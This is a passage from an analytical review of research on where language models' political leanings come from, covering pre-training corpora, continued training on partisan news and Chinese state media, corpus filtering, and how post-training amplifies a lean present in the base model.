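In the second version, the pre-training datasets and the base models did not match on open foreign policy. The documents opposed it on balance, while the models' answers supported it. Ceron and colleagues read the material and found that the test statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about subjects such as the war in Ukraine, the conflict in the Middle East, detention at Guantánamo Bay and American trade policy. Someone could easily support closer European integration and oppose American military involvement abroad, so there was little reason to expect the two scores to agree.

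The newer counts no longer show this conflict. In the OLMo 2 pre-training data, 859 documents were classified as favouring an open foreign policy and 534 as opposing it. The second version, which used an older classifier, Llama 3.1 70B, reported about as many on each side. But the models still answered questions written for European voters, so the documents and the questions may be no closer in subject than before, even though the scores now agree better.

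Similar mismatches could affect other issues. "Restrictive financial policy" covers both spending cuts and efforts to reduce public debt, and the left may want to reduce debt by raising taxes. The documents in a corpus could oppose cuts to public services while a model's answers opposed tax rises, and both would count as opposition to the same policy. Xu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking models about particular legal disputes and searching for documents about the same disputes.

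### How a shared lean produces a high correlation

A correlation across issues can also be high when the model and the data agree on nothing except their general direction. Here is an invented example with four policies that the left supports and four that the right supports:

| Policy | Data | Model | Data, left as positive | Model, left as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
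| Left 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Left 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Left 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Right 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Right 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Right 3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Right 4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the data and the model in the second and third columns is 0.95. In the last two columns, we reversed the sign for the right-wing policies so that a positive score always means a left-wing position. This only changes the wording, like replacing "restrict migration" with "allow more migration", but the correlation falls to 0. In this example, knowing where the data lean furthest left doesn't help us predict where the model does.

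The original correlation was high because the scores form two clusters. Scores for both the data and the model are positive on the left-wing policies and negative on the right-wing ones, and the distance between the clusters is larger than the variation within them.

The real data have the same structure, so we can test how much a shared lean would achieve by itself. Imagine a model that leans left with equal strength on all eight issues. It scores 0.5 on each policy the left supports and −0.5 on each policy the right supports, and has no information about which issues the corpus cares about most. Using the document counts in the latest version, we find that this model would correlate with the data as follows:

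| Dataset | Correlation with a model that leans left equally on every issue |
|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.90 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.91 |
| Dolma (OLMo 2) | 0.93 |
| Dolmino (OLMo 2) | 0.96 |
| OLMo 2 DPO data | 0.97 |
| OLMo 2 SFT data | 0.99 |

The choice of 0.5 doesn't matter, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the scores. A model that leaned left at 0.05 on every issue would have the same correlation.

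The imaginary model's correlation is thus at least as high as the real models' average. The real models' correlations with the Pile and RefinedWeb were below 0.90, and none in the second version was above 0.93. The comparison with the second version is rough because that version used a different classifier for the documents. Even so, a correlation of 0.88 on these issues gives no reason to think that a model has learned anything more specific from its data than a general lean to the left.

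The models may still have learned something more specific. To find out, researchers could recode every issue so that left is positive and calculate the correlations again. We can do this with pairs of datasets. Dolma and the Pile correlate at 0.99 before recoding and 0.97 afterwards, so they lean left on much the same issues and to similar degrees. Dolma and the OLMo 2 SFT data correlate at 0.93 before recoding but only 0.45 afterwards, which is not significantly different from 0 with eight issues. The correlation between a model and its data could stay high after recoding, as it does for Dolma and the Pile, or fall sharply, as it does for Dolma and the SFT data.

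Another limitation is that the data lean left on all eight issues. If one corpus had favoured tougher policing, and the model trained on it had too while still leaning left on other issues, that would be much better evidence than another issue on which both lean left.

The study by Xu and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem. If a general lean to the left explained OLMo's match with Dolma, Democrats' answers should predict OLMo's answers about as well as Dolma does. According to the Williams test, they predict them less well. The study also uses 32 specific cases with rulings in both political directions, so there is more variation for the corpus to predict. Its correlation of 0.63 is therefore more informative than the 0.88 from Ceron and colleagues, provided the document scores are right.

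Correlation also can't show whether a model exaggerates the political leaning of its data. If a model's score is twice the data's score on every issue, the correlation is 1, just as it would be if the scores were identical. OLMo 2 answered far more consistently after post-training, yet its correlations with the data hardly changed. To find out whether a moderately left-leaning corpus had produced a strongly left-leaning chatbot, a developer would have to compare the scores directly.

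### Matching a corpus the model never saw

Pre-training corpora take such similar positions that a model's agreement with one of them can't show which one it learned from. In the latest version, the positions of the four pre-training corpora correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of the Pile and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.997. If a model's positions correlate at 0.88 with the Pile's, their correlation with RefinedWeb's must be between 0.84 and 0.91, whatever text the model was trained on.

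Xu and colleagues found a significant match between GPT-4o's positions and those in Dolma, although OpenAI has not disclosed what the model trained on. GPT-4o may well have trained on many of the same web pages, but its post-training could also have produced the match.

Ceron and colleagues suggest that models from different developers may have such similar politics because their training corpora are similar. This is reasonable, especially for base models, where post-training can't have caused the match. But the corpora vary too little for researchers to test the idea. Falcon 2 and Pythia trained on corpora with almost identical positions, yet their correlations with those corpora in the second version were 0.82 and 0.63. Something other than the corpora's positions must explain that gap, and Ceron and colleagues point to the inconsistent answers of base models.

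A more demanding test is whether a model matches its own corpus better than it matches other developers' corpora. T0 matched its own corpus, C4, more closely than the others, but the difference wasn't significant. The test would work best with corpora that lean in opposite directions on some issues, but the English-language corpora that researchers have examined so far are too similar. Experimenters can create this variation by training copies of the same model on text with different politics.

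## Does training on politically slanted text change a model's answers?

Researchers have trained models on politically slanted text from a censored encyclopedia, a partisan news site and a government-controlled newspaper, and each time the models took on some of the slant. But these sources differ in more than their politics, and none of the experiments reproduces a chatbot's initial training on a web corpus.

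### Censored and uncensored encyclopedias

The simplest comparison again uses word embeddings. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015, with Baidu Baike, its main substitute in China. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publishing them and makes editors register their real names. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the site returned an error.

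Another team had already trained word2vec on each encyclopedia and published the vectors. Yang and Roberts used the association score s from the WEAT, with positive and negative words as the attributes, but compared one set of target words in two embeddings:

d = (mean s in Baidu Baike − mean s in Wikipedia) / (standard deviation of s)

A negative d means the concept has less favourable associations in Baidu Baike. The positive and negative words came from two lists. One reflected Communist Party propaganda, which contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, and the other came from a general dictionary of evaluative words.

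| Concept | d, propaganda words | d, general words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events involving the party | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Figures the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Figures the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

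Most of the differences are in the direction Yang and Roberts predicted, though not all are statistically significant. The result for freedom depends on the word list. In Baidu Baike, freedom is closer to chaos and decline than in Wikipedia, but its general associations are no more negative.

The results for dissidents contradict each other, probably because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Of the 18 figures on the list, 12 have more pages linking to them in Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike is 16 times larger. Censorship can therefore leave a model with weak associations instead of negative ones. Researchers who count the documents on each side of an issue would miss this effect, because they can't count pages that censorship kept from being published.

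Yang and Roberts tested whether the associations affect a practical task by training classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative. All the classifiers learned from the same labelled headlines, but some received the words as Baidu Baike vectors and others as Wikipedia vectors. The most accurate type, a neural network, was right about 83% of the time with Baidu Baike vectors and 82% with Wikipedia vectors. The errors differed, however: a simpler classifier labelled "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative when it used Baidu Baike vectors, but as positive, matching the human label, when it used Wikipedia vectors.

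All three types of classifier rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively when they used Baidu Baike vectors. For freedom, the gap was 0.13 in the simplest classifier but only 0.04 in the neural network. Ratings of headlines about the Communist Party differed little, even though the party had the largest gap in the embeddings. So slant in the embeddings doesn't always produce equal slant in a classifier's ratings.

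This comparison has one advantage over the later experiments because each embedding was trained from scratch on its encyclopedia. But Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of censorship from the effects of other differences between the encyclopedias. Baidu Baike's editors might have written about democracy differently from the other encyclopedia's editors even if nobody had reviewed their work.

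### Partisan news and Reddit posts

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and widely cited experiment. The researchers collected six sets of English text of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. They removed posts and articles that a classifier flagged as hateful, then continued pre-training RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each set separately.

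The researchers measured the result with the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each proposition followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it assigned to words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response to each proposition, and another model judged whether the response agreed with it. The test scores social and economic views separately from −10 to 10, with positive scores for conservative social views and right-wing economic ones.

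Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Feng and colleagues describe most of the other shifts as relatively small. For RoBERTa, they give these averages:

| Text | Average change, social axis | Average change, economic axis |
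|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The three Reddit sets reportedly moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.00-point shift from the left-leaning set alone, because three shifts averaging 1.60 add up to only 4.80. Feng and colleagues may have let shifts in opposite directions cancel out, in which case the typical shift was larger than the average in the table.

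Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for longer. Its economic position stayed near the centre, and its social position changed without approaching either end of the scale. In another test, they split each training set at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre, which fits the growing polarization of American politics. But when RoBERTa was trained on right-leaning Reddit posts, the later posts left it further left on economics than the earlier ones did. Feng and colleagues suggest that it picked up anti-establishment views on the economy.

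The Political Compass is a fragile measure, so it helps that Feng and colleagues also tested the models on practical tasks. They trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The partisan versions' scores varied with the group that the hate speech targeted:

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
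|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against white people. Feng and colleagues say that the right-leaning versions also tended to do better on hate speech against men, but one right-leaning version had the best score for that group and the other had the worst. Most of the differences are only one or two points.

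When detecting misinformation, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and right-leaning versions did the reverse. Accuracy fell from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa to 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. These modest effects show that training on political text can change how a model performs other tasks, as well as how it answers a questionnaire.

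### Chinese state media in training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues published six studies of how government-controlled media affect language models. They began with what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as following a government script, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

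In their first study, they looked for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189 million Chinese documents. They compared documents by the five-word sequences the documents had in common, and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.2. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs above this threshold, and each found copied wording in at least 85.6% of them. Overall, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%.

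Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most were web pages containing some of the same passages, not exact reprints. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that this recirculation makes official wording look like part of the general information environment.

A search by web address would therefore miss most of this text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, for pages from state media websites. They made up 0.2% of the Chinese text, which is close to 12% of 1.64%, although the corpora and lists of websites differ. The share was much higher in some languages with less text online, reaching 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur.

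Li and colleagues also found that, among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They attribute the latest jump to independent outlets blocking crawlers. State media still made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025.

Developers of commercial chatbots don't publish their training text, so in their second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words, and counted how often the models completed the phrase almost exactly. The rates ranged from 3% to almost 10%, at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The openings of the official phrases had more varied continuations in CulturaX,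 so the rates can't be explained by those phrases being easier to guess. The models had probably seen the official text in training, but a model can memorize a phrase without favouring the government in its other answers.

### Training Llama on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers:

1. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese in pre-training.
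2. They continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news; other state-controlled news with similar topics, dates and lengths; or ordinary web text from CulturaX, leaving out documents that resembled state-coordinated media.
3. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. Each copy then received the same supervised fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.
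4. They asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable than that of a Llama 2 model with the same fine-tuning but no extra Chinese text.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the copies gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference. With 144 questions, the 95% interval is roughly 73% to 87%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This percentage measures how often the answers were more favourable, but not by how much, so Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately. Scripted news again had the largest effect.

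When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original Llama 2 answered yes. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, it answered no and called China a democracy, while the model trained on ordinary web text still answered yes. Not every answer followed this pattern. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on ordinary web text answered yes without reservation, while the one trained on other state-controlled news mentioned unfair rules.

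All three sets of text, including the ordinary web text, made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government on average. The effect of scripting is the difference between the model trained on scripted news and the other two, so scripting accounts for only part of the rise from 50% to almost 80%. The ordinary web text may favour the government because censors have removed criticism of it, or because people writing in Chinese tend to view China more favourably than people writing in English. It may also still contain state media, since Waight and colleagues removed only text that resembled their two sources. Improving the model's Chinese could also have changed the answers by itself. But answers about other countries changed much less, so the extra text did not just make the model more positive about everything.

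Scripted news also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text. The effect on English answers was smaller. Waight and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. When they translated the few thousand general examples used for fine-tuning into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect. The much heavier post-training of a commercial chatbot might reduce the effect further.

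### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they tested whether a pro-government slant was stronger when people asked questions in Chinese, as it should be if the models had learned it from Chinese text. In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that evaluators couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 52.8% of the time.

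With language models as judges, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The difference was larger in the more capable model from each company. It extended to Russia and North Korea in several models. The fifth study found similar results using real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from ChatGPT users and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

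The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The researchers asked questions in that language and in English about each country's leaders and institutions. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government compared with those in English. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

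Waight and colleagues report on a companion website that they repeated the tests of memorization, prompt language and press freedom with newer models and found the same patterns. They did not repeat the training experiment with these models.

The tests of commercial models are consistent with state media shaping the models' answers, but there are other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may favour their government for reasons other than state media. A question in Chinese also suggests that the user is Chinese, and post-training may have taught the model to give answers such a user would like. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much text they produce online. Waight and colleagues ruled out one alternative, that the models are simply more positive about every country in some languages. When the researchers asked about China and the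 United States in the same 37 languages, the pattern disappeared. They say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

### Could the original corpus have had the same effect?

Feng et al. and Waight et al. both provide causal evidence that training on political text can change a model's answers. Like other continued pre-training experiments, theirs don't show where the model's original lean came from.

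These experiments could overstate or understate the effect of an ordinary web corpus. The extra text was far more one-sided than a web corpus, which may have made it more effective at changing the model's answers. A model trained on both sides has to stay good at predicting both, while a model trained only on scripted news does not. But the experiments also used very little text, which could lead them to understate the effect. Each example in the Llama experiment had at most 512 tokens, so the first 6,400 examples contained no more than 3.3 million tokens. A web corpus with trillions of tokens contains far more political text, even if it is only a small share of the total.

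The order of training probably exaggerates the effect, because both experiments added the slanted text near the end. Models tend to be more influenced by recent text, since each update can overwrite what they learned earlier. Researchers could check how much the timing matters by training on the slanted text first and then on ordinary text for much longer. If the shift in the model's answers faded, the timing would explain much of the original result.

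RoBERTa and GPT-2 are also tiny by current standards, and even Llama 2 13B is much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. To save computing power, Waight and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. More capable commercial models show a larger gap between Chinese and English answers, which suggests that greater size doesn't prevent this kind of slant, but those models also differ in training data and post-training.

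The language of the new text may matter more. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that the new text had few existing patterns to compete with. RoBERTa had already been trained on a great deal of English, and most of its shifts on the Political Compass were small. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments use different measures. If it holds, a few thousand slanted articles would have much less influence in English than in a language with little training text.

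The experiments also cover different kinds of politics. Favouring the Chinese government is different from leaning left or right, so only the work by Feng and colleagues directly concerns the lean that most chatbot studies measure. That work used older models and measured their lean with the Political Compass.

Neither team trained language models from scratch on corpora that differed only in political balance. A test that needs less compute could follow the pronoun-swapping experiment on Pythia, but replace some left-leaning documents with right-leaning ones on the same topics. Few documents lean either way in the corpora that Ceron and colleagues sampled, so researchers could reverse the imbalance without changing much else. If the model still leaned left by the same amount, that would be evidence against the claim that a different corpus would have produced a different lean. Researchers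 would have to rerun a large part of training, though, because a short rerun might not change a lean the model had already learned.

### Filtering political text

Developers who filter political text from a corpus could provide similar evidence by also training a model on the unfiltered version. Ordinary quality filters don't seem to change a corpus's political leaning much. Ceron and colleagues examined four pre-training corpora that were selected and filtered differently, and found that their political positions were almost the same.

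The Latvian company Tilde deliberately filtered politically slanted websites out of the training data for its 30-billion-parameter model, which covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tilde blocked websites under European Union sanctions and others known for disinformation. These included the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI training data. An audit cited in the paper found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. This doesn't prove that the claims came from training, because chatbots can also find articles through web search.

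Even after websites were blocked, the Russian data contained a good deal of pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian text. So Bergmanis and colleagues had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters, and removed the clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They argue that Russian law punishes opposition to the war in Ukraine and to official policy on LGBT people, so Russian web text on these subjects is mostly one-sided. They did not apply the same filter to the other languages.

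But this method selects documents by subject, not viewpoint, so it would remove a Russian essay against the war along with an article defending it. The model would then have to learn about the war mainly from text in other languages, and what it learned may not carry over fully to its answers in Russian. In the Llama experiment, Chinese text affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English.

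Nobody knows yet whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues couldn't afford to train a second model without the filter, and they did not test the finished model for political bias. They found no standard test that covers their main languages, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They could get a first answer more cheaply by training two small models, one with the removed documents and one without, and asking both, in Russian, about the war.

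## Is the lean already present before post-training?

Experiments show that training on slanted text can change a model's politics, but they don't show when today's chatbots acquired their lean. If the lean comes from the pre-training corpus, a base model should already have it. Researchers have tested this by asking base models and the assistants built from them the same questions. Some conclude that pre-training sets the direction of the lean, while others conclude that the lean comes mainly from post-training.

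### The same direction at every stage

Ceron and colleagues questioned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 as a base model, after SFT, after DPO, and in its finished Instruct version. On the eight policy issues, all four versions leaned the same way and differed only in how strongly. The base model's lean was the weakest, and on two issues it was not significantly different from zero. The Falcon 2 base model also showed no significant lean on two issues, and Pythia showed none on four.

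The base model's positions correlated at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3 and 0.91 with those in Dolmino 3. The correlation with the matching dataset was 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. Ceron and colleagues take the small increase as a sign that the model and data already agreed by the end of pre-training. But a correlation ignores the size of the scores, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of the lean comes from pre-training.

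The SFT data also lean the same way as the pre-training corpora, and significantly more strongly on five of the eight issues. When the model's answers become more left-leaning after SFT, the cause may be the political content of the example conversations, or it may just be that the model has become better at answering questions.

OLMo 3 is the only model in the study with public data for every stage. A base model may have learned from instruction data or chatbot text before post-training. Ceron and colleagues list FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers that other developers use for fine-tuning, among the pre-training sources of OLMo 2, the previous generation. Recent web pages also contain text that chatbots wrote.

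### Base models near the centre

The view that the lean comes from post-training goes back at least to 2023, when Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with opinion surveys. Later papers summarise their result differently. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) say it showed that base models started further right and moved left after fine-tuning. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) describe it as a left lean that was stronger in instruction-tuned models. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the cause was the crowd workers who write instruction data, because they tend to be young, well educated and liberal.

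*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several more papers, including Rozado (2024), as finding that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base versions. The pattern has exceptions. Fulay and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues as finding right-leaning answers on some topics.

Faulborn and colleagues made the comparison with more varied prompts, using 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Each statement appeared in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning. Across these three versions, ten ways of asking and three runs, every model answered each statement 90 times. The base versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral scored around zero, the centre of the scale, while the instruction-tuned versions of all three leaned left.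 The most left-leaning models were roughly halfway between the centre and the end of the scale, and no way of asking moved the tuned models to the right. GPT-4 was close to the centre, so post-training doesn't always produce a strong lean.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) places base and tuned models on the same scale as American voters. The researchers used policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 people each time. They used principal component analysis to reduce each respondent's answers to one left–right score. On the 2022 questions, respondents who called themselves strong Democrats averaged −3.06. Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers scored its most common answer to each.

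The base models were mostly within about one point of respondents who identified with neither party. After tuning, all three scored about −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to strong Democrats:

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Llama moved least because its base version already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training either introduced the partisan pattern or substantially amplified it. If it only amplified the pattern, Ceron and colleagues could be right that the direction comes from pre-training.

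### What does a score near the centre mean?

A base model may score near zero because it has no lean, or because it often fails to answer the question. Suppose a model supports a left-wing policy 75% of the time when it responds to the content of the question, which gives a stance score of 0.5. If four out of five of its answers are random, the measured score is only 0.1. Post-training that only taught the model to respond to the question nine times out of ten would raise the score to 0.45. The lean would then seem to come from post-training, even though the model's underlying preference had not changed.

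The results from Faulborn and colleagues can be read this way. They discarded many of the base models' answers as unrelated or unclear, so their estimates for those models are much less certain than those for tuned models. Their measure also gives zero to a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite. This is a sensible way to treat inconsistent answers, but it gives a moderate model and an inconsistent one the same score.

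Aldahoul and colleagues took the most common of ten answers to each question, which reduces noise, so random answers are a less likely explanation for their results. If a model gave the liberal answer 60% of the time, independently on each run, its most common answer would be liberal on 63% of the questions and conservative on only 17%, with ties on the rest. A systematic habit, such as always choosing the first option, could still hide a lean. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version did this. The other three usually gave the same answer whichever order the options came in, but so would a model that supported every proposal. If about half the proposals were liberal and half conservative, that model would score near the centre.

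The prompt may also matter. In their main survey test, Aldahoul and colleagues told models to pretend to be a US voter. If they gave base models the same instruction, a base model that predicted voters' answers well should score near the middle of the electorate, whatever views it would express without it. Removing the instruction changed deployed models' answers only moderately, but this may not hold for base models, because post-training has given deployed models a default persona.

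Llama 3.1 70B is by far the largest of the three base models and probably the best at following a questionnaire. It was the only one with a clear left lean before tuning, at least on the 2022 questions. Smaller base models may have a lean that doesn't show in their answers, but one model isn't enough to establish this.

Aldahoul and colleagues add that tuning made the models' views more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, and used the variance to measure consistency. If every answer takes a side, the variance is 1 − m², where m is the average answer. The variance therefore falls whenever a model moves from an even mix towards either side, so the greater consistency is the same leftward shift measured another way.

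*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get usable answers from base models. When asked a question directly, base models rarely had "yes" or "no" among their ten most likely next words. So the researchers showed the model 60 political questions with the answers of a real Swiss member of parliament, then asked it to predict that member's answer to another question. They repeated this for 192 members and compared the model's average prediction with the members' actual answers.

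We can calculate the predictions of Llama 3.1 70B by adding its bias scores to the share of members who agreed:

| Statement | Members who agreed | Base model's average prediction | Tuned model's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time | 30% | 51% | 3% |
| Punishing criminals is more important than reintegrating them | 49% | 46% | 30% |
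| The innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures | 45% | 54% | 45% |
| Digitalization offers more opportunities than risks | 89% | 65% | 90% |

For this base model, a moderate score mostly reflects uncertainty. Its predictions stay fairly close to 50%, even where the members were far from evenly divided. Predicting 50% every time would produce almost the same error as the model's apparent overestimate of support for stay-at-home parenting. Across all seven test questions, the base model predicted individual answers correctly 54.5% of the time, less than the 61.6% from always choosing the more common answer. The tuned version reached 83.9%.

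Tuning moved the model to the liberal side of parliament on parenting and punishment, but Haller and colleagues found no systematic lean in either version across the seven questions. Of the models they tested, only GPT-3.5 had a mostly liberal bias. This doesn't contradict the surveys that found a lean, because those surveys test what a model says when nobody has specified a point of view. Here the 60 answers specify whose views to express, so the method tests how well the model represents other people's politics.

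A score near zero is therefore ambiguous, but a consistent pattern away from zero is harder to explain without a lean. Random answers would average out to about zero, and a habit of agreeing would tend to raise support for left-wing and right-wing policies alike, unless the statements were worded unevenly. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model mostly supported the left-wing policies and opposed the right-wing ones, which is reasonable evidence of a weak lean in that model. The other two comparisons provide good evidence that post-training makes the visible lean much stronger, but they can't establish that there was no lean beforehand.

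### How post-training builds on the base model

Pre-training and post-training also interact. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a standard formula for the result of idealised RLHF:

new probability of an answer = (1/Z) × base model's probability × exp(β × reward)

The reward is the score that the reward model gives the answer, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we compare a left-leaning answer L with a right-leaning answer R, Z cancels:

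log(L/R after training) = log(L/R before training) + β × (reward of L − reward of R)

In this formula, the base model's lean and the reward's lean add together. If a base model chooses the left-leaning answer 55% of the time and the last term is 1.5, the trained model chooses it 85% of the time. If the base model had leaned slightly right, choosing the left-leaning answer 45% of the time, the trained model would still choose it 79% of the time. The first case would look like post-training had amplified a lean from pre-training, even though a corpus with the opposite lean would have produced nearly the same chatbot.

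The two terms aren't fully independent, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on identical data. The experiment shows that reward models trained on identical preference data can end up with different values if their base models differ, although love and freedom don't correspond to left and right.

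Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar result. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They used a design called cross-tuning:

1. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, which normally receive different instruction data.
2. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other model's, using three random seeds for every combination.
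3. They measured all the biases in the resulting models and tested whether the results grouped more clearly by base model or by instruction data.

The results grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. On a measure of group separation that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both values are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets.

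On a test of how believability affects the judgement of valid arguments, the base models OLMo and T5 scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). Their original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. After Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo-based models still scored negative and most T5-based models positive. Something in each base model had therefore influenced the direction of a bias that hardly showed before fine-tuning. Similarly, even if a base model scores near the centre on a political survey, its pre-training may still influence the lean that appears after fine-tuning.

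The experiment can't show that the pre-training text is the cause, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning, whereas the main rival explanation for political lean is preference training. Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have helped preserve the base models' tendencies.

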